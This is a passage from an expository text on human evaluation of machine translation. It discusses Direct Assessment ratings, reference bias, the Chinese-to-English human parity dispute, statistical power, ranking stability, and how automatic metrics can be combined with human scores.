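Microsoft used DA to check whether new versions of its translation systems were better. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) released 2.3 million ratings of 4,380 systems, collected between mid-2018 and early 2021. The ratings cover 101 languages and 232 translation directions, with an average of about 525 ratings per system.

The company kept the slider but changed much of what had caused trouble at WMT. Its raters were paid bilingual speakers who compared the output with the source. The company tracked their performance, permanently dropped anyone who failed quality control and deleted that person's latest ratings. Each evaluation compared two to four systems on the same 500 or so sentences, and every rater scored the same number of sentences from each system. Kocmi and colleagues averaged the raw scores without standardising them,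 because they didn't assume that a rater's scores followed a bell curve.

Using the same sentences also allows a more sensitive test. In this invented example, a new system is slightly better than an old one on every sentence:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 90 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Old system | 85 | 69 | 56 | 38 | 27 |

WMT's rank-sum test does not account for which sentence each score belongs to. The gap of about 5 points is small compared with the differences between sentences, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.35. Microsoft used the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which is based on the difference between the two systems' scores on each sentence. All five differences favour the new system, which would happen by chance one time in 32, so p is about 0.03.

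Even with this test, Kocmi and colleagues found a significant difference in only 1,717 of the 3,344 system pairs they analysed. Many pairs consisted of a strong system and an improved version of it, so some of those without a significant difference may have been nearly equal in quality. Each comparison used its own set of about 500 sentences, so the large total did not make differences within a pair easier to detect.

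Microsoft's records are good evidence that a company can use DA as a routine check for years and in many languages. But they can't show that the rankings were right, because the researchers treated the ratings as the correct answer and had no independent standard to compare them with.

### Human scores as training data for metrics

Microsoft's researchers collected these rankings to find out which automatic metrics agree with them. Some of those metrics had been trained on human ratings. COMET, one of the best known, is a neural network that predicts a quality score from the source, the machine translation and a reference. Its developers started with a language model already trained on text in many languages, then trained it further to predict human scores for translations, including WMT's standardised DA scores. Kocmi and colleagues list BLEURT and ESIM as other metrics trained on human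 judgments.

Single DA ratings are noisy, but a neural metric can still learn from them. Training usually minimises the squared difference between the metric's prediction and the rater's score. If one rater gives a translation 40 and another gives it 80, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is 60, their average. With enough examples, random errors largely cancel out, much as they do when a system's ratings are averaged.

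Shared errors don't cancel out, whether they come from raters or from standardising their scores. If raters consistently give higher scores to outputs that reuse the reference's words, the metric will learn to do the same. If a system's outputs regularly appear beside human translations, their z-scores will be too low, and the metric may learn to mark down whatever those outputs have in common.

Microsoft's results suggest that the WMT ratings used to train COMET contained a useful signal. Among the 1,717 pairs with a significant difference, COMET's ranking matched the raters' 96.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for BLEU. Microsoft's raters worked from the source and were not WMT's crowd workers, so COMET can't have succeeded just by reproducing the crowd workers' habits. Training on human ratings explains only part of COMET's success, though, because Prism, which uses a neural network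 but no human ratings, reached 94.5%.

Noise distorts results more when researchers test metrics on single segments. Suppose two raters' scores each equal the true quality plus a random error of the same typical size. If their scores correlate at r, even a metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with either rater at only √r. For English-to-Japanese, the median Pearson correlation between raters in the calibration set was 0.27, so a perfect metric would reach about 0.52. Averaging 15 ratings per segment would raise that ceiling to about 0.92. A metric that correlates at 0.5 with single ratings may be nearly perfect, or it may have learned to reproduce mistakes that the raters share. Researchers can't tell which by collecting more DA ratings from the same kinds of rater.

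## What raters are shown: reference, source and surrounding text

Raters can share an error because they all see the same text. In the original version of DA, they must treat the reference as the correct meaning. *Reference bias* is an unfair effect of that reference on the score. An output may score too high because it uses the reference's words, or too low because it is a good translation worded differently. Mistakes in the reference, like the one about the Slovenian tunnel, also affect the score.

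A correct reference can still mislead raters. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. Some translators will choose one reading, perhaps because their language requires it. If the proposal is Mohan's in the reference, a rater has reason to mark down an output in which it is Ravi's, although the English allows both.

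### Do references distort the scores?

In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) tested whether the choice of reference affects ratings. They used 100 Chinese news sentences, each with one machine translation and four professional human translations. Twenty English speakers, in four groups of five, rated how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed, on a five-point scale from "None" to "All". Each group saw a different set of references. Five bilingual raters scored the same machine translations against the Chinese source.

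Pairs of raters who saw the same reference agreed slightly more (average kappa 0.197) than pairs who saw different references (0.163). Fomicheva and Specia reported that this difference was statistically significant and concluded that references strongly bias raters. Kappa for the bilingual raters was 0.190.

For example, the output "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control", but only 2.0 in the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself". Such cases were probably more common here than in ordinary test data, because the researchers chose sentences for which the output resembled some references much more than others.

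Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that Fomicheva and Specia's margins of error were too narrow because they had estimated them from small random samples of rater pairs. With a standard calculation, the ranges for same and different references overlapped, so a kappa difference of 0.034 could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues, who include two of DA's designers, concluded that the experiment contained no evidence of reference bias.

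That goes too far, because the groups also gave different average scores:

| Reference shown | Average human score (1–5) | BLEU score of the same outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

The reference probably did affect the scores. Ma and colleagues dismissed the gap of 0.76 between the highest and lowest groups because the averages of individual raters who shared a reference differed by as much as 0.97, but the average of five raters should vary much less than one rater's average. Given the spread within the groups, the highest and lowest of four group averages would typically differ by only about 0.3 points by chance.

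It is less clear how the reference affects scores. Raters who saw Reference 4 gave the highest scores, even though the outputs shared the fewest words with it, as its low BLEU score shows. If raters mainly rewarded shared wording, those scores would have been the lowest. A reference that raises or lowers every score equally also doesn't change the ranking of systems, and standardising would remove most of that shift in this experiment, since each rater saw only one set of references.

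To test DA itself, Ma and colleagues paid professional translators to correct the same 100 outputs and 70 English-to-Spanish ones. The translators saw the source and the output but no reference. They changed only what was wrong, so a good translation with unusual wording should score high beside its corrected version. Mechanical Turk workers then rated the outputs in two runs, once beside an ordinary reference and once beside the corrected version. Each output's score in each run was the average of at least 15 ratings.

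The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese-to-English and 0.854 for English-to-Spanish. BLEU, which rewards shared wording, correlated with the scores from the corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588, so the raters were clearly doing more than matching words. Even two runs with the same reference would not agree perfectly. If two single ratings of an output correlate at 0.4, for example, two averages of 15 ratings will correlate at about 0.91, so reference bias could have lowered the 0.885 result only slightly.

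Two outputs stood out because raters scored them high when shown the corrected version and low when shown the reference. In one case, the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the source was "A straightforward man", the output was "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple, unpretentious man) and the reference was "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues accept both Spanish versions as correct. They fairly argue that isolated cases don't prove a general bias, but in both cases a good translation lost points because of the reference.

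### Comparing DA with corrections

In *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018) used much more data. Nine neural systems translated 603 sentences from TED talks, from Dutch to German and from Romanian to Italian. Bilingual linguists scored every output with DA, both against the source and against a reference. Nine professional translators also corrected the outputs, working from the source.

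The researchers counted the edits needed to turn each output into the closest of the nine corrected versions. This is a fair measure of how much was wrong with it, because nine versions cover many acceptable wordings. They also counted the edits needed to turn the output into the independent reference, which mostly measures how different the wording is. Better translations need fewer edits, so the correlations with DA are all negative. The table leaves out the minus signs:

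| Correlation with DA scores | Dutch-to-German: closest correction | Dutch-to-German: reference | Romanian-to-Italian: closest correction | Romanian-to-Italian: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters saw the source | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Raters saw the reference | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Raters who worked from the source never saw the reference, so the correlations of about 0.2 between their scores and similarity to the reference show how much better translations tend to resemble it anyway. When raters could see the reference, the correlation rose to 0.36, and their scores agreed less with the translators' corrections. This happened in both language pairs, and bilingual linguists did all the rating, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain it. Of the three studies, this one provides the best evidence that references influence DA scores.

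The result is compatible with the high correlations that Ma and colleagues found. Their Chinese-to-English outputs came from a collection published in 2006 and included many poor translations. Such large differences in quality easily outweigh the influence of the reference. The neural systems in the TED talk data were probably closer in quality, so wording could affect the scores more. Bentivogli and colleagues also had as few as two ratings per sentence from each version of DA, which lowers all the correlations but can't explain why the reference had more influence when it was on the screen.

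References therefore seem to have a small effect compared with the difference between a good translation and a bad one. They could still matter when two good systems are nearly tied, especially if one consistently chooses the same words as the reference. None of the three studies tested whether the reference changed a ranking of systems, so the size of that risk is unknown.

The effect may be stronger in automatic metrics. Gain and colleagues gave COMET good translations but replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated sentence. Its score fell more than ten times as far with the wrong reference as with the wrong source. This may be because COMET was trained partly on DA scores from raters who saw the reference but not the source, but the experiment didn't test this.

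### Scoring against the source

In *source-based DA*, a bilingual rater sees the source and the output and uses the slider to rate how accurately the output conveys the source's meaning. Raters see no reference, so a faulty or unusual one can't affect the score. The organisers of IWSLT, a yearly workshop on translating speech, first used this version on a large scale in 2017. Raters there gave higher scores when they saw the source than when they saw a reference. The higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, since raters could also be overlooking errors, but the difference is another sign that references affect ratings.

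Source-based DA also lets raters score the existing reference translation alongside the system outputs. When the reference is itself the standard, as *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) explains, it can't receive a meaningful score. The organisers of WMT's 2019 German-to-English evaluation therefore needed a second human translation to compare with the systems.

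Raters who compare a translation with its source must know both languages, which is probably why WMT kept references for most translation into English. Ma and colleagues add that comparing texts in two languages is harder and takes longer.

A cheaper option is to show raters neither the source nor a reference. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), monolingual raters who read the output with its surrounding text reached conclusions comparable to those of bilingual raters. With that context, raters can spot a sentence that doesn't fit. But if a system mistranslates "The minister accepted the plan" as "The minister rejected the plan", a rater without the source will notice only if something else in the article contradicts it.

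### The human parity dispute

Microsoft researchers used source-based DA to support their claim that their Chinese-to-English system translated news as well as professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. This definition is risky because a small or noisy evaluation is more likely to miss a real difference, which would then count as parity.

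The researchers did take more care than is usual in such evaluations. Bilingual crowd workers rated three versions of the Microsoft system, a new human translation, a machine translation that people had corrected, WMT's original reference and three other systems. The researchers ran the evaluation three times on one set of sentences and once on each of three other sets, with three raters for every item. The new human translation did not score significantly higher than the best Microsoft version, Combo-6, in any of the six runs. Across the three repeated runs combined, Combo-6 averaged 69.0 and the new human translation 68.5.

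WMT's original reference averaged only 62.1. In reference-based DA, raters would have judged Combo-6 by comparing it with a worse translation, and they would have had good reason to mark it down wherever it improved on the reference. The problem has probably grown since then. *REBEAL* (2026), a benchmark for automatic metrics, starts from the premise that human references are no longer the best translations available.

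#### Source texts that were already translations

The most damaging objection was that half of the Chinese "source" sentences were themselves translations from English. To test both directions cheaply, WMT had translated about 1,000 sentences from Chinese news into English and 1,000 from English news into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, so it is probably easier for a machine to translate back.

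Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that the original Chinese had a more varied vocabulary than the translated Chinese, with a 13% higher ratio of different words to all words. They then had five people rank the Microsoft output, the human translation and Google Translate's output. For sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's. For those first written in English, Microsoft's ranked slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

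Microsoft's own ratings contain the same pattern. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, divided them by the original language of the text:

| Mean DA score | All sentences | Originally Chinese | Originally English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 68.5 | 67.1 | 70.0 |
| Combo-6 | 69.0 | 64.3 | 73.8 |
| Different sentences rated | 181 | 92 | 89 |

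Combo-6 scored 9.5 points higher on the originally English sentences than on the other half, while the human translation scored 2.9 points higher. The apparent tie came from averaging a machine lead of 3.8 points on the originally English half with a human lead of 2.8 points on the other. The two halves contain different articles, so topic could explain some of the change, but it is hard to see why it would raise the machine's score so much more than the human translation's.

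The human translation may also have been weaker on the half of the test set originally written in English. One original sentence was "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). Microsoft's human translators, working from the Chinese version, wrote "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", which drops the word "loft". The Microsoft system kept it, and both professional translators in the study by Toral and colleagues preferred the system's version. The researchers suspected that Microsoft's vendor had used inexperienced translators or lightly corrected machine translation, in which case the system had matched work below a professional standard.

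#### Who rated, and how much they read

Toral and colleagues also questioned the use of crowd workers. Two of their five raters were professional translators and three were language technology researchers. The professionals separated the human translation from Microsoft's more clearly and agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.254, compared with 0.130 among the researchers). This is weak evidence about expertise in general, because the professionals' kappa comes from a single pair. One professional was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, so some of the difference may come from the professionals being better at noticing bad English.

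The remaining objection was that Microsoft's raters saw sentences in random order, so they could not detect some errors. For example, a system might call the same official "the director" in one sentence and "the chairman" in the next, and each sentence would look fine alone. Microsoft's system was likely to make such errors because it translated one sentence at a time, whereas human translators could read the whole article.

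Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had raters choose between a human translation and Microsoft's machine translation, either sentence by sentence or for a whole document. When judging the adequacy of whole documents, raters preferred the human translation in 52% of judgments and the machine translation in 37%. For isolated sentences, they preferred the human translation in 41% and the machine translation in 50%. Context therefore changed which translation raters preferred more often, although the experiment had few raters and they often disagreed.

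#### Running the evaluation again

Graham and colleagues accepted the objections about context and translated source texts, but thought the critics had introduced new problems. Both groups of critics had gone back to ranking, with few raters and low agreement. Toral and colleagues had also relied on TrueSkill, a method that produces a ranking from a limited number of comparisons, instead of a standard significance test. Läubli and colleagues had used only 55 documents.

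They criticised Microsoft's evaluation for using too few different sentences. Microsoft reported at least 1,827 ratings per system, but these included control items and covered only 181 sentences, with about nine ratings of each. If scores vary as much as in the earlier example of repeated ratings, this gives a system average about as precise as one rating for each of 420 sentences.

For the new evaluation, the researchers used only articles originally written in Chinese and had Mechanical Turk workers rate the sentences in their original order. They compared Combo-6 with the human translation and the corrected machine translation. The 131 workers gave 13,214 ratings, 6,606 of them from workers who passed quality control. The human translation averaged 80.3, significantly more than Combo-6 at 76.5 and the corrected machine translation at 76.6. Each average covers roughly 900 different sentences.

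This confirmed the critics' main conclusion that Combo-6 had not reached parity with the human translation, and that including translated source texts had helped make it look as if it had. Combo-6 did tie with the corrected machine translation, and the large number of sentences makes that tie meaningful. But a machine translation corrected by people is a different standard from a human translation written from scratch.

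Some of the criticism from Graham and colleagues was weaker. A small sample makes it easy to miss a real difference, which is a serious problem for a claim that no difference exists. But the critics had mostly reported differences, which are harder to blame on a small sample. The complaint about low agreement also applies to DA, whose raters often disagreed in later WMT campaigns. Half of the ratings in the new evaluation came from people who failed quality control.

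The new evaluation also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much context mattered. In standardised scores, the human translation led Combo-6 on the originally Chinese sentences in Microsoft's data by 0.14 when raters saw the sentences in isolation, and by 0.11 when they saw them in order. These figures are only roughly comparable because the raters and the mix of systems differed, but they don't suggest that context widened the gap. The best evidence that context matters is still the direct comparison by Läubli and colleagues.

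It is also unclear what the workers compared the translations with. The paper describes the task as set up like WMT's evaluations on Mechanical Turk, which used a reference for translation into English. If this task did too, the scores depended on yet another human translation, and reference bias could have affected the result. Hassan and colleagues had avoided that problem by hiring bilingual raters.

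Translated source texts are a much greater problem when people compare machines with humans, or rely on BLEU, than when they use DA to compare machines with each other. Graham and colleagues divided the DA scores from WMT's 2017 and 2018 campaigns in the same way. Nearly every system scored higher on source texts that were translations, with average gains from 1.65 points for Russian-to-English to 18.04 for English-to-Latvian. But most systems in a competition gained by similar amounts, so their order usually changed little. The worst case was Turkish-to-English in 2018, where the systems' DA scores on the two halves correlated at only 0.703. Their BLEU scores correlated at 0.106.

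### Sentences in context or whole documents

Graham and colleagues tried two ways of adding context to DA. In the *segment-in-context* version, raters see the sentences of a document in order, all translated by the same system, and score each one. In the *whole-document* version, they read the entire document and give it a single score. The workers in the new evaluation did both, with these results in standardised scores:

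| | Segments in context | Segments rated | Whole documents | Documents rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | +0.143 | 902 | +0.184 | 114 |
| Corrected machine translation | +0.038 | 904 | +0.090 | 107 |
| Combo-6 | +0.036 | 863 | +0.050 | 106 |

The human translation led Combo-6 by 0.107 on segments and by 0.134 on documents, but only the lead on segments was statistically significant. Someone who ran only the whole-document version could therefore have claimed human parity under Microsoft's definition.

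A document score can reflect everything that affects how well an article reads, including whether names and terms stay consistent and whether one sentence follows from another. But it yields only one number for several minutes of reading. The documents here had about eight segments each, so scoring each segment would yield about eight numbers from the same reading. Graham and colleagues calculate that with only 55 documents, the usual test would have had about a 19% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the human translation and another Microsoft version, Combo-5, on originally Chinese sentences. Raising that chance above 80% would take about 385 documents.

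They recommend scoring segments in context as a compromise. However, when an error involves several sentences, raters may disagree about which to mark down. If a translation switches from "the director" to "the chairman", one rater may mark down the second sentence, another both, and a third neither. WMT's control documents later showed that bad sentences can also lower the scores of neighbouring sentences.

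Scores from the same document therefore tend to rise and fall together, so 902 segments don't provide as much information as 902 unrelated sentences. For documents of m segments whose scores correlate at ρ, a common approximation is

effective number of segments = total number of segments / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If each document has eight segments and their scores correlate at 0.1, 902 segments give about as much information as 530 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 290, which is below the minimum of 385 set by Graham and colleagues. Even 290 is far more than 114 documents, so segments in context are usually the better choice for ranking systems. Whole-document scores are more useful for judging whether an article works as a whole, if there is enough money to have raters read several hundred articles.

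## Sample size and the chance of repeating a ranking

When an evaluation finds no significant difference between two systems, they may be equally good, or there may be too few ratings to show which is better. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means the test will miss one in five real differences of that size.

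For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, each system needs about

n = 12.4 / d²

ratings, where d is the gap between the systems' true means, measured in standard deviations of the ratings. The 12.4 comes from 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)². An observed gap must be at least 1.645 standard errors to be significant, and the true gap must be another 0.842 standard errors larger for 80% of evaluations to reach that threshold. The 2 is there because both systems' means contain random error.

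| Gap in standard deviations | Gap in points, if the standard deviation is 30 | Ratings per system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 310 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1,240 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 4,950 |
| 0.03 | 0.9 | 13,700 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many ratings. When Graham and colleagues repeated the 2012 evaluation, they had roughly 1,300 adequacy ratings per system, enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.1 but not much less. Their Spanish-to-English Systems C and B were 0.03 apart on adequacy. If that was the true gap, the test had about a 19% chance of detecting it. An observed gap had to reach 0.065 to be significant, so any significant result would have shown a gap more than twice the true one. With 475 ratings per system, the number used for the 69.7% result, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect rises to 0.16, so most of those systems were probably well apart.

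In their work on translated source texts, Graham and colleagues calculated the power of the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which WMT uses, in its two-sided form. They described the gap between two systems by how often an output from the better system scores lower than one from the worse system. If the systems are equal, this happens 50% of the time.

| How often the better system's output scores lower | Power with 385 segments | Power with 1,485 segments | Power with 2,970 segments |
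|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 47% | 30% | 81% | 98% |
| 48% | 16% | 47% | 76% |
| 49% | 8% | 16% | 27% |

If scores follow a bell curve, 47% corresponds to a gap of about 0.11 standard deviations. WMT's usual sample of about 1,500 segments per system was therefore large enough to detect gaps of that size, but it would miss a gap two-thirds as large more than half the time.

### Rating the same segments

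The formula assumes that the two systems' ratings are unrelated. If raters score both systems on the same segments, a paired test like Microsoft's can allow for how difficult each segment is, and the number of ratings needed for each system falls to about

n = 12.4 × (1 − ρ) / d²

where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' scores on the same segment. At a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the work.

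In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured the benefit in WMT data from three kinds of human evaluation. The first, DA+SQM, is DA with labels on the slider. In the second, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark each error with a type and a severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. In the third, Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark errors before they use the slider.

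| Data | Method | Extra variance without pairing |
|---|---|---|
| English-to-Chinese, 2023 | DA+SQM | 16% |
| Japanese-to-English, 2023 | DA+SQM | 18% |
| Czech-to-Ukrainian, 2024 | ESA | 56% |
| English-to-German, 2022 | MQM | 128% |
| Chinese-to-English, 2022 | MQM | 128% |
| English-to-Russian, 2022 | MQM | 181% |

For a gap of 0.1, an extra variance of 16% means that pairing would reduce the number of ratings needed from 1,240 to about 1,070. With the MQM figure of 128%, it would fall to about 540. The two figures come from different languages and years, but rater noise probably explains part of the difference between them. Pairing can't remove an error that affects only one of the two scores, and slider ratings contain many such errors.

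### When ratings are not independent

Ratings from the same person, like scores from the same document, are not independent. If someone prefers one system's style, that preference affects all their ratings, and standardising doesn't remove it.

Suppose ten raters share the work equally, and each favours one of two systems by a personal amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across raters. With 1,240 ratings per system, random error in the ratings gives the gap between systems a standard error of 0.040. The raters' preferences contribute another 0.032 (0.1/√10), which recruiting more raters would reduce but collecting more ratings from the same ten would not. A test that allows for these preferences has 62% power to detect a true gap of 0.1, instead of 80%. A test that ignores them will find a false difference about 10% of the time, instead of 5%.

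### What Microsoft's evaluations could detect

Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, examined 4,004 comparisons from Microsoft's DA records, with about 600 ratings per system. For each language pair, they looked for the *minimum detectable effect*, which they defined as the gap above which at least 95% of comparisons were significant. In most cases it was larger than the typical gap between the systems:

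| Language pair | Minimum detectable effect, in points | Median gap between systems, in points |
|---|---|---|
| English-to-French | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| English-to-German | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| German-to-English | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Italian-to-English | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| English-to-Japanese | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Japanese-to-English | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, only Japanese-to-English had a median gap large enough to detect. Microsoft therefore spent much of its rating budget on comparisons that did not show which system was better.

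These figures probably overstate how sensitive the evaluations were, because the observed gap and the significance test come from the same ratings. If the true English-to-French gap were exactly 3.8 points, the observed gap would fall below 3.8 about half the time by chance, and many of those results would not be significant. However, Wei and colleagues used the rank-sum test, and Microsoft's own paired test might have detected smaller gaps.

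Wei and colleagues estimate that Microsoft would have needed at least twice as many ratings for half of its comparisons to be reliably significant. Some gaps will always be too small to detect at a reasonable cost, and others are obvious with fewer ratings, so they suggest that organisers collect ratings in three batches and test after each. Organisers would stop if the difference was already significant, or if p was above 0.5 and a significant result had become unlikely.

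Repeated testing raises the risk of finding a false difference, to about 11% with three tests at the usual threshold of 0.05. Wei and colleagues therefore lower the threshold for each test to 0.0221, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. In simulations, stopping early achieved the same average power with 990 ratings per comparison as a fixed plan did with 1,200, a reduction of 18%. With three times the budget, the reduction was about 27%.

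The researchers simulated the larger samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing ratings, so those results are less certain. The method suits a company comparing two systems better than WMT, which has to rank a dozen or more at once.

### Would a second evaluation agree?

Power is the chance of detecting one difference. A WMT ranking contains many, and readers want to know whether repeating the evaluation would give the same ranking. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this with MQM data in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, so their results apply to DA only by analogy.

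Their measure, *Stable Ranking Probability*, is the chance that a second evaluation keeps the order of every pair that differed significantly in the first. The differences don't have to be significant the second time, but the standard is strict because a single reversal counts as a failure. If an evaluation finds 20 significant differences and each pair has an independent 98% chance of keeping its order, all 20 will keep their order only 67% of the time.

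The stability measure can also give a weak evaluation a high score. An evaluation that finds no significant differences gets a perfect score because it has none that could be reversed. Stability is therefore useful for comparing ways of assigning the same amount of work, but it can't replace statistical power.

Riley and colleagues used professional translators' evaluations of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. Three translators rated every system's translation of each document, giving nearly 140,000 segment ratings. The researchers simulated smaller evaluations by choosing which of these ratings to include, then checked how often the rankings agreed. Most of the simulated repeats used the same documents with different assignments of raters, so they don't show how consistent a ranking would be on new texts.

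#### Who rates what

Giving all the systems' versions of a document to the same rater helped the most. For English-to-German, this roughly doubled the Stable Ranking Probability compared with assigning outputs without restriction. Giving each rater equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped a great deal, though usually less.

DA's original tasks used that second arrangement, but WMT partly lost it when the evaluation moved to whole documents. The ranking changes that Knowles found in WMT's DA data support the same advice. But DA may benefit less than MQM, because pairing reduced the variance much less in the DA+SQM data.

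The results on workload conflict. English-to-German rankings were more stable when raters did equal amounts of work, while English-to-Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of it. Riley and colleagues trace this to how the raters disagreed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Average agreement between two raters | English-to-German | English-to-Chinese |
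|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems on a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Ranking systems on all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The English-to-Chinese raters often disagreed about individual documents, but their overall rankings were similar once they had rated many. When one person rated most of the documents, these disagreements averaged out, and it mattered little who that person was. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement. Equal workloads are sensible because a ranking that depends mostly on one person can be repeatable and still reflect that person's preferences.

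#### Standardising and repeated ratings

Converting scores to z-scores made rankings more stable. The gain was often modest when raters had equal workloads and saw every system's version of a document, but much larger when assignments were uneven. For English-to-Chinese, standardising could fully make up for not having the same rater see every system's version of a document. It is therefore most useful to organisers who can't control which outputs each rater sees.

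For a fixed number of ratings, rating each output once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating outputs from half as many documents twice. This agrees with the earlier calculation for DA, in which a system's mean is most precise when every rating is of a new segment.

### When a metric is more accurate than the raters

An automatic metric usually gives the same text the same score every time, so its rankings are stable, but they may be wrong every time because the metric favours some kinds of output. If human raters make random errors but share no bias, their average scores give the right ranking in the long run, though any one evaluation may be wrong.

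If two systems are truly 2 points apart and each has 600 ratings with a standard deviation of 29 points, the human averages will put them in the wrong order about 12% of the time. A metric whose scores vary little between samples will nearly always put this pair in the same order, whether right or wrong. If it misorders fewer than 12% of such pairs, it ranks them more reliably than the human averages do.

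Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, made this comparison for 1,324 pairs of systems, using DA ratings from WMT's 2016–2019 evaluations of translation into English. They repeatedly resampled the ratings to estimate how often human averages would choose the wrong system. With all of WMT's ratings, at least 1,300 per system, the figure was about 5%. They also estimated how often metrics would be wrong even with unlimited test text:

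| Metric | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 8.6% |
| chrF | 10.5% |
| BLEU | 12.7% |
| TER | 17.3% |

BERTScore uses a neural language model to compare an output with a reference, while the other three metrics compare words or characters. Wei and Jia found that BERTScore was about as accurate overall as 600 human ratings per system, which is more than the minimum of 500 that Graham's software recommends. Its advantage over human ratings is greatest when there are few ratings or the systems are close in quality.

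Even better raters would need large samples, because a system's translations vary in quality from one sentence to the next. Wei and Jia considered an ideal rater who always gives a translation the average score crowd workers would give it. This rater would still need at least 10,000 ratings to reliably detect a 1-point difference between two systems. At WMT in 2019, fewer than 3 points separated the top five Chinese-to-English systems.

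Differences in BERTScore were also significant in more than half of the pairs where differences in human ratings were not. This shows that BERTScore consistently rated one member of the pair higher, but not that the higher-rated one was better.

The comparison defines the better system as the one that crowd workers would prefer after unlimited ratings. If the workers share a bias, a metric with the same bias will look more accurate than it is. This is plausible here because BERTScore compares outputs with a reference, as many of the raters did. Professional translators might prefer a different system, in which case the metric and the crowd could both be wrong. The result also depends on having a good metric. On a set of expert-rated summaries, the best metrics picked the wrong system almost 30% of the time.

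### Combining human ratings with automatic scores

Organisers don't have to choose between the two. In *prediction-powered evaluation*, raters score a small sample and a metric scores both that sample and many more segments. Gao and colleagues estimate the gap between two systems as

combined gap = H + λ × (M₂ − M₁)

H is the gap according to the raters, M₁ is the metric's gap on the segments they rated, and M₂ is its gap on the segments they did not. The weight λ depends on how closely the metric's scores follow the raters'.

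Suppose raters put system A 2 points ahead on 200 segments. The metric puts it 5 points ahead on those segments but 3 points ahead on 2,000 others, which suggests that the rated sample happened to suit system A. With λ = 0.5, the combined gap is 2 + 0.5 × (3 − 5), or 1 point. If the metric always favours system A by the same amount, that bias is in both M₁ and M₂ and cancels out.

When there are many more unrated segments than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is approximately

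saving = r²

where r is the correlation, across segments, between the raters' score differences and the metric's. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the ratings, and one with a correlation of 0.2 saves 4%.

The measured correlations are low, averaging 0.24 for the English-to-Chinese DA+SQM data and 0.22 for Japanese-to-English across all the metrics and pairs of systems that Gao and colleagues tested. Squaring these averages gives savings of about 6% and 5%. The true average saving is somewhat higher, because a few strong correlations save disproportionately many ratings. Good metrics also save more than average ones, and MetricX, a neural metric, narrowed the margin of error much more than BLEU did. But saving 40% of ratings, the figure that Gao and colleagues use to explain their measure, would require a correlation of 0.63.

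The average correlations were also low for ESA (0.25) and MQM (0.17 to 0.23), so slider noise isn't the only obstacle. Metrics usually predicted the score of a single translation better than the difference between two translations of the same sentence. This may be because metric scores reflect how difficult each sentence is, and comparing translations of the same sentence removes much of that effect.

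However, Wei and colleagues estimated that only 23% of the variance in WMT's 2021 crowd DA ratings came from real differences between translations, with the rest due to noise. Even a perfect metric could therefore reduce the number of ratings needed to score a system by at most about 23%, and one that correlated at 0.5 with true quality would reduce it by about 6%.

The combined method's main advantage over a metric alone is that its margin of error can be trusted. Gao and colleagues tested GEMBA, a metric that uses a large language model. The 95% confidence intervals contained the human result only about 30% of the time with GEMBA alone, but close to 95% of the time with GEMBA and human ratings combined.

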